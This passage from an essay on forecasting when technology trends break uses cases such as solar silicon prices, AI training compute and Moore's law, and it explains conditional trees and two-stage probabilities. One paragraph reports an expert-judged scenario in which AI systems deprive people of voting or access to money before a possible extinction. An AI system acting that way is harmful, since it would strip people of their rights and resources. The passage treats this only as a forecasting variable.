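At about 10 grams of silicon per watt, the increase in open-market silicon prices would have raised the silicon cost of a panel from $0.30 to over $4 per watt. Whole panels sold for only about $4 per watt in 2008, so most manufacturers must have bought much of their silicon on cheaper long-term contracts, and their costs must have risen less than open-market prices suggest.

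New plants opened just as the financial crisis reduced demand. By January 2012, panel prices had fallen to about $1 per watt, near or below the old learning curve. A forecast that ignored silicon would have been poor for 2008 and good for 2012. The fourth condition failed because the learning curve had no term for the price of silicon.

### The training-compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, a figure OpenAI later corrected to 3.4 months. The corrected figure is equivalent to 11.5-fold growth a year, more than twice the recent rate.

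Researchers argued in two forecasts that cost would end the compute trend. Ryan Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), estimated that the cost of the largest training run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would rise from about $10 million to $200 billion, about 1% of American output, in roughly five to six years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, depending on how much governments and companies would spend. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University calculated that if the trend continued, the largest run would by 2026 cost as much as the American economy produces in a year.

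Both arguments were correct about the ceiling, but the trend ended far below it. AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in OpenAI's data, dated from October 2017. GPT-3 came out 31 months later and used only about twice as much computation. Had computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown about 550-fold. GPT-3's final run probably cost only a few million dollars, so developers had not run out of money.

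More likely, researchers had used up a one-time gain. In 2012, a leading model trained for about a week on two ordinary graphics cards. Five years later, DeepMind could use thousands of specialised chips. A field can make that jump only once, and further growth requires bigger budgets and new data centres. The trend was also based on a few record runs, the last of which was unusually large. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected data on more than 100 models and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010.

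The fifth condition, a workable way to select the right model, therefore failed. Carey's estimate was an upper limit and didn't turn out to be wrong, but it didn't indicate that growth would slow almost immediately. Lohn and Musser went further and expected increases in computation to drive less of AI's progress, but training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Growth had slowed from an extreme rate to one that was still very fast, and neither forecast had estimated that slower rate.

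### Reasoning models

Until 2024, developers improved their language models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers could now also improve results by using more computation to answer each question. OpenAI reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

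Researchers had seen years earlier that more computation during use might substitute for more training. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that 15 times more computation during play could replace about ten times more training. Epoch AI analysed the same trade-off in several kinds of system, including language models, in July 2023. That month Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs and was joining OpenAI, wrote that a general version of the method could bring huge gains. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was developing new reasoning technology code-named Strawberry.

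A careful reader could therefore have named the method and probably the company. Outsiders could not have known how well the method worked, because the decisive experiments were private, so the third condition failed. Anthropic's staff have a similar advantage over outsiders now, because they can see the scores of unreleased models. Forecasters could have watched what researchers published and where they went to work, but they could have estimated only a rough date from these signs. Many other methods had enthusiastic supporters at the same time, and most of those methods never changed the trend.

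### Breaks that did not come

People have predicted the end of Moore's law since the early 1970s. In 1972, Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that transistors could not get much shorter than about a quarter of a micrometre. Manufacturers passed that length in the late 1990s. Predictions about optical lithography, which prints circuits with light, failed in a similar way. In a 1995 history of the technology, Rebecca Henderson explained that experts had treated the performance of lenses and other components as fixed, but the supposed limit kept moving as those components improved.

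The chip industry's roadmaps repeatedly forecast a slowdown before it happened. Kahng's slides show that the 1994 edition expected chip features to shrink by 30% every three years, but manufacturers took only two. The 2001 edition predicted a return to three years for memory chips, to which Kahng added "so we have said before". The 2007 edition still forecast a three-year cycle. Intel took about two years per generation until 2012 and longer for the following generations, so the slowdown came almost two decades after the 1994 forecast.

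Kahng's slides also use "red brick" for a technical requirement that has no known solution. Someone who predicted a break at every red brick would have been wrong most of the time. For example, the insulating layer in transistors was becoming too thin to stop leakage, and the 2001 roadmap required a new material for fast processors by about 2007. Intel began selling chips with such a material in November 2007. The new material kept transistors shrinking, but it came too late to sustain the clock-speed trend.

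The warning about leakage current was correct for clock speed, which stopped rising partly because of it, but was a false alarm for the number of transistors, which kept rising. Similarly, the first forecast that developers would run out of text was right that the limit was real, but the limit had not stopped larger training runs by 2024, the predicted date.

Gordon Moore made one of the best forecasts of a slowdown. Gelsinger recounts that Moore predicted in 1975 that the number of devices on a chip, which had been doubling every year, would double only every two years in the 1980s. The number on Intel's processors then doubled every 1.96 years. Moore had split the growth into larger chips, smaller features and cleverer layouts, and reasoned that engineers had nearly exhausted the gains from layouts. This let him forecast both the slowdown and the rate that followed. Forecasters can split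 the growth of training compute in a similar way, into better chips, longer runs and other parts.

Predictions of sudden acceleration can also be false alarms. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to technology and human thought in general. In 1909, he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

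### The results compared

The number in the last column is the position of the failed condition in Castle and colleagues' list.

| Regime | What held it in place | Who gave a warning | Direction | Timing | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising clock speeds | Falling voltage | Gelsinger and Kahng, 2001 and 2002 | Right about power, though official projections kept rising | No date for the end of the trend | Projections left out power (4) |
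| Cheap oil | Spare capacity and willing exporters | Shell, 1972, and Akins, 1973 | Right | Shell about two years late | Date too uncertain (6) |
| Rising American house prices | Credit that relied on prices not falling nationally | Baker, 2002 | Right | Almost four years early | Probability too low (6), and hidden bank loans (3) |
| Falling solar prices | Surplus silicon from chip makers | Woditsch and Koch, 2002 | Right | About two years early | Learning curve left out silicon (4) |
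| Compute doubling every 3.4 months | One-time move from a few chips to thousands | Carey, 2018, but he named cost | Right | Upper limit years too late | Trend fitted to a few record runs (5) |
| Progress mainly from larger pretraining runs | No general way to use more computation while answering | Jones, 2021, and Epoch AI, 2023 | Right about the method | No date | Key results were private (3) |
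| Moore's law, until about 2012 | Steady replacement of old manufacturing methods | Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972, and several roadmaps | False alarm | Years to decades too early | Warnings assumed that existing methods would not improve |

In five of the six breaks, someone identified the relevant condition or the new method at least a year beforehand. None of the warnings gave the date to within a year. The predicted dates were too early for house prices and silicon and too late for oil, so a forecaster couldn't have corrected them all by shifting them in the same direction.

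Forecasts rarely failed because the causes didn't exist or there was no relevant information, the first two conditions on the list. More often, forecasters had the information but left it out of their model, or gave the break far too low a probability. This is encouraging, because they can correct these mistakes without a new method. But the cases people remember may be unusually predictable, since a break with no warning makes a less instructive story.

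### How common sudden jumps are

A forecaster can avoid relying on a few famous cases by starting from a larger collection. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, including building height and explosive power. It measures each jump by how many years early the new result came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

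Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump worth at least ten years of progress. Twelve trends (32%) had a robust jump of at least a century, meaning one that clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events caused all of these robust jumps. They include the first nuclear weapons, which were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Explosives had improved only about fourfold over the previous thousand years.

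AI Impacts chose its trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, and Discover reported that AI Impacts offered $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. AI Impacts therefore calls the 32% a loose upper bound on the share among similar trends, though it may have missed jumps in periods it didn't study. Trends averaged 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump over a ten-year forecast.

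We can learn little about AI from this figure, because quantities that grow fast almost never jump far enough to count. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, a ten-year jump is a sudden increase by a factor of 5^10, or almost ten million. A hundred-year jump would require a factor of about 10^70. A sudden tenfold increase in training compute would put compute only 17 months ahead of its trend, so it would not count in the study, although it would make any forecast for the next few years badly wrong. AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system that persuaded many researchers to use neural networks, did not count as a ten-year jump either.

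The counts also depend on the curve that the researchers extend. The size of British warships jumped 11 times by one measure and six by another if they extend a linear or exponential curve, but never if they extend a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The main counts leave out changes in the growth rate, which matter more for most AI forecasts. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

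Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that someone watching the right trends could plausibly have foreseen one of the large jumps. In 1957, the first intercontinental missile cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between continents from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An unpowered missile can cover that distance only if it starts at several thousand knots, many times as fast as any plane. Rockets were improving faster than planes but could not cross an ocean, so their speed didn't yet affect the record. Someone who tracked their range could have predicted that the record would jump once rockets could fly far enough. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, followed the same pattern.

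AI forecasters can look for similar thresholds. A system may improve steadily at research tasks but have little effect on a company's output until it can complete whole projects without help. Output could then rise abruptly, even if the system kept improving at the same rate.

### Selection and hindsight

The six breaks can disprove the claim that nobody could have foreseen any of them, but they can't show how often forecasters succeed. Even if they were a random sample, a success rate of five in six would have a 95% confidence interval from 36% to over 99%. The six breaks also leave out warnings that weren't followed by a break, such as decades of warnings about chip density.

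Anyone who searches for warnings after a market falls will almost certainly find one. Suppose 1,000 people write about a market, and each has an independent 1% chance of predicting its fall by luck. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. Baker's paper shows that someone could have reasoned correctly in 2002, but not that a reader at the time could have picked him out from everyone else. His argument about rents is better evidence of his skill than the later fall in prices.

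People's memories of their own forecasts can also shift toward what they believe happened. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall those estimates, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Wack had better reasons than these students to remember what he expected, but his 1985 account may be distorted in the same way.

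Hindsight also affects what people call a break, because a tester who chooses the series after seeing the result can find either a break or continuity. Fisher and Severini describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's view that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, while growth across successive technologies stays exponential. In Kurzweil's terms, clock speed was one curve that levelled off, and multi-core chips carried computing forward. But for a company whose software could use only one core, the regime ended in 2004.

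Old roadmaps allow a fairer test than famous breaks do, because someone can score every line in them. The 2001 edition was about right or a little cautious on the size of memory features, but far too optimistic on clock speed and voltage. It projected that fast processors would run on 0.6 volts in 2010, when they still needed about one volt. The clock speed and voltage errors have the same cause, so they count as roughly one break. The 2007 edition projected that factories would be able to start using 450-millimetre silicon wafers from 2012. The industry never made the change, but few people remember this failure, so a list of famous breaks would leave it out.

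## Turning dependencies into probabilities

A two-stage forecast makes it easier to see when someone has left out a dependency or given its failure too low a probability. The forecaster first estimates the probability of each regime, then the outcome within each one, and adds up the results:

P(outcome) = P(regime 1) × P(outcome in regime 1) + P(regime 2) × P(outcome in regime 2) + …

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and when that would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their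 AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying the two stages gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. 2050 is therefore the median only if we assume that AGI will arrive this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the second stage reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because multiplying two group medians isn't the same as multiplying each expert's answers.

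The AI Futures Project's dates also need a first stage. For example, Halstead's 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. A reader might think that a long slowdown has a 30% chance of happening, and that an Automated Coder would then have a 30% chance of arriving by January 2030. That reader's forecast would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30%, or 51%.

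### The survival arithmetic

Suppose a regime has five dependencies, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, all five survive one year with probability 0.95^5, or 77%, and three years with probability 0.95^15, or 46%.

A milestone can still arrive after a regime ends. If it has a 60% chance of arriving within three years when the trend holds and a 15% chance when the trend breaks, and the trend has a 46% chance of holding, the forecast is 0.46 × 60% + 0.54 × 15%, or 36%. A forecaster who assumes that any broken dependency rules out the milestone would get only 28%.

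The survival figures depend heavily on how the dependencies relate to one another:

| Assumption | All survive one year | All survive three years |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent dependencies | 77% | 46% |
| The same five, but a shared shock with a 3% yearly chance ends them all | 87% | 67% |
| The same five, but developers find a substitute half the time | 88% | 68% |
| Twenty independent dependencies | 36% | 5% |

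In the second row, each dependency still has a 5% chance of failing each year, but most of that comes from the shared shock. A recession, for example, could reduce revenue, investment and factory orders together. Shared causes make it more likely that every dependency survives, because there are fewer separate ways to fail, but they also make it more likely that many fail together. Five independent dependencies would all fail in the same year about once in three million years, while the shared shock has a 3% chance each year of making them all fail. Substitutes may not help in such a year, since a developer that has lost its funding can't buy more chips as a substitute for longer training runs.

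Some breaks speed progress up. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an acceleration within three years that outweighs any failed dependency and raises the milestone's chance to 95%. The old trend's chance of continuing falls from 46% to 37% (0.8 × 46%), but the milestone's chance rises from 36% to 48%. A forecaster who considers only breaks that slow progress would therefore underestimate the milestone's chance.

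Long lists cause a related error. Someone can turn five dependencies into twenty without learning anything, for instance by listing processors, memory, packaging and servers separately and giving each the 5% originally assigned to chip supply as a whole. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won. The later stages should have had higher probabilities, because a candidate who had survived the early ones was stronger than Silver had assumed. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy.

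A forecaster can check a list of dependencies against the past. If the growth of training compute had depended on twenty independent conditions, each with a 5% yearly chance of failing, its chance of lasting the six years since 2020 would have been about one in 470. With five conditions, it would have been 21%. The long list is therefore probably wrong, although this evidence is weakened by people's tendency to study trends that happened to last. To correct the list, a forecaster can merge dependencies that share a cause and estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier dependencies have held.

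### Conditional trees

Researching every dependency equally is rarely worthwhile, so a forecaster needs to find the questions whose answers would change the forecast most. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to do this in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree starts from an ultimate question and adds earlier events, each with an estimate of how much it would change the answer. Their ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

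McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record. In each interview, which took about an hour, the interviewer asked for the probability of extinction, then for events at least 10% likely that would change that probability a lot. The interviewee then chose the best of these events. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction was if the event happened and if it didn't.

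To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about the ultimate question each answer would remove on average. The uncertainty of a probability *p* is its entropy:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For an event *C*,

share of uncertainty removed = 1 − [P(*C*) × H(if *C*) + P(not *C*) × H(if not *C*)] / H(now)

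Here is the calculation for two invented events that would affect the 36% milestone:

| Event | Chance of the event | Milestone if it happens | Milestone if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government bans large training runs | 1% | 2% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Chip makers cut their investment plans | 25% | 15% | 43% | 5.4% |

The ban would move the forecast further, but it is so unlikely that asking about chip makers' plans is worth about ten times as much. McCaslin and colleagues noticed that interviewees fairly often made the opposite choice, suggesting dramatic, improbable events instead of likelier, duller ones.

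McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (*p* = 0.025). But even the best of the 13, about an AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective human response, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty. A question about revenue from deep learning came third, at 1.7%, while a popular question about restrictions on computing power would remove 0.13%.

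These results measure how much eight people expect to change their minds, so they can't show whether the changes would be right. The superforecasters were also fairly sceptical of extinction risk, and they made some of their estimates in under a minute. McCaslin and colleagues want to check from 2030 whether forecasters update as they predicted. The team found the process very labour-intensive and suggests writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

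Forecasters can also disagree about which way an event should move a forecast. Experts in the study thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems had first deprived many people of things like voting or access to their money. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that such a warning might prompt governments to act and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each event, and that a similar group in another study would have become less worried after a series of deadly incidents. An AI accident could likewise move a capability forecast either way, since it could lead to a pause or to a government-backed race. Forecasters should therefore record which way an event would move their forecast before it happens.

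Conditional trees can reveal shared causes too. McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters for the probability of combinations, such as two events happening and two others not happening. If a forecaster gives a combination a much higher probability than the product of the separate probabilities, they expect those outcomes to occur together. Five dependencies have 32 combinations, so it's more practical to ask about the two or three pairs most likely to share a cause.

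Others have since used the same approach. METR (2025) worked with the institute to ask eight experts and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate if AI achieved various results on tests of AI research ability. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public forecasting website Metaculus opened the ultimate question and four of the best indicators to far more forecasters.

### Scenario sets that state their assumptions

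A conditional tree estimates how events change the probability of one outcome, while a scenario fixes a set of events and describes the outcome that follows. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations' project Advanced AI: Possible Futures, presents five scenarios with two endings each and lists the assumptions behind every scenario. One scenario, Plateau, assumes that useful data runs out and synthetic data doesn't replace it, that AI agents remain unreliable on long tasks, that businesses adopt AI slowly, and that investors lose interest.

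The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. The answers have 512 possible combinations. The centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It tried to choose factors that didn't cause one another, so it left out the data shortage, chip supply, a recession and a conflict over Taiwan, which affect the outcome through other factors.

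The centre considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it so that policymakers would take each one seriously. Readers also can't work out the probabilities by counting scenarios. For example, the centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It explained that it did so because these futures were less useful for policy, not because they were unlikely. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than it is. If Plateau's four assumptions were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

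Stories are better than lists at showing how one failure leads to another. In Plateau, a trade war makes data centres more expensive, a recession threatens and funding runs out while developers are already short of data. The stated assumptions also let readers check the story against events. Plateau describes a general shortage of investment by late 2026, but capital spending was then close to $1 trillion a year. Without probabilities, though, nobody can work out how much that miss should count against the centre's judgement, or how far to raise the chances of the other scenarios.

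A scenario set can also be too narrow. In all five scenarios, training compute starts out growing 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, and its growth then slows, apart from some exceptional years. Epoch AI estimates that compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so the set leaves out the simplest future, in which that trend continues. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and combined them with probabilistic forecasts.

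### What the forecasting record shows

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, it asked them what share of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

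The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three in total. Each extra solution adds almost seven percentage points. But a 2025 paper by the institute had also found underestimates on three other benchmarks, so chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

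The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons suggest that the experts extended the old trend after growth had already sped up. In April 2026, the longest task that AI systems completed with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. This implies a doubling about every seven months, the average rate since 2019. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

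The experts' longer forecast is harder to explain. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply that each doubling after 2026 will take two and a half to three and a quarter years. The experts may have expected a shortage of chips, money or data, or they may just have picked a date that felt reasonable, so we can't tell from the median date alone which dependency to watch.

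Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses cases where forecasters overestimated progress. It also notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but very different dates for human-level AI, because one of them doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards it. They disagree about a dependency, whether gains on tests carry over to real work, and better benchmark forecasts won't settle that.

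The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how the group combined them. The group had also dropped some old predictions, so the two grades aren't fully comparable.

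The errors had several causes. Coding uplift scored far worse than the other measures, mainly because the group had overestimated its value in early 2025, before METR published evidence that AI was helping programmers less than they thought. The starting point was wrong, but the trend may have been about right, since the AI Futures Project still believes that uplift grew a lot that year. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, as one of the forecasters explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. No growth trend could have predicted that decision, but readers could notice the miss because the scenario stated it openly.

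Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and had reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. If the horizon doubles steadily from 1.5 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. His model is more complicated, but the shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of his revision.

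Lifland's experience supports leaving room for unknown dependencies. An earlier model of his gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and he chose 2030 instead because he suspected the model had left something out. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The median forecast for general AI on Metaculus has moved much further. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd reported that it had been about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by the end of 2024. It has since stayed in the early 2030s. Computing power was already growing quickly in 2020, so faster growth can't explain much of a 40-year change. More likely, forecasters changed their minds about whether training larger language models could lead to general AI. But this is a guess, because the median doesn't show why forecasters changed their estimates.

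Most errors with a traceable cause therefore came from the trend, because forecasters started from the wrong value or assumed the wrong growth rate. That may partly reflect which questions have been graded so far, since few dependencies fail within a year and the long-range forecasts that rely on them most can't be graded yet.

The wording of a question can also cause errors. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, but had reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that 40% of the panel would choose rapid and 60% moderate would answer 40% for rapid, while giving it no chance of being the most common choice. The institute agreed to correct its description of the results.

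### A one-page template

This example applies the two stages to training compute. The probabilities are illustrations, and a forecaster should replace them.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2029, Epoch AI will estimate that at least one training run has used 5 × 10^28 operations |
| Starting point | The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 |
| Regime | Training compute grows about fivefold a year |
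| Date of forecast | December 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, then every three months |

The forecaster then lists the dependencies, including an entry for those nobody has thought of, and gives each entry a probability. Each probability covers the whole period and counts only failures that developers can't make up for.

| Dependency | Chance of failure | Signpost |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and paying customers | 15% | Alphabet, Amazon and Meta plan to spend less than 10% more in 2027 than in 2026 |
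| Chips and memory | 10% | The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows less than 1.8-fold in a year |
| Permission to train | 10% | A law or an agreement between developers limits the size of training runs |
| Power | 5% | Developers postpone three or more gigawatt-scale sites for lack of electricity |
| Usable data | 5% | The same growth in compute brings smaller gains, mostly in subjects with little text |
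| Anything else | 10% | Two estimates of the largest run in a row fall well below the trend |

If all six were independent, they would survive with probability 56%. But a fall in funding would probably reduce chip orders too. If half of the chip failures happen together with a funding failure, the chance that at least one of the two fails is 20% instead of 23.5%, and overall survival rises to 58%. With a 10% chance that growth speeds up whatever else happens, the forecast is:

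| Regime | Probability | Chance the claim is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth speeds up | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| The trend holds | 53% | 80% | 42% |
| Growth slows | 37% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 59% |

By the March review, the three companies will have announced their spending plans. If the funding signpost has appeared, the forecaster might raise the chance of a funding failure from 15% to 40%, which would lower the forecast to about 50%.

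In January 2030, the forecaster should grade the dependencies as well as the claim. If every dependency held but the run was too small, the forecast assumed too high a growth rate. If growth slowed for a reason that wasn't on the list, the forecaster has found a hidden dependency and can add it to the next forecast.
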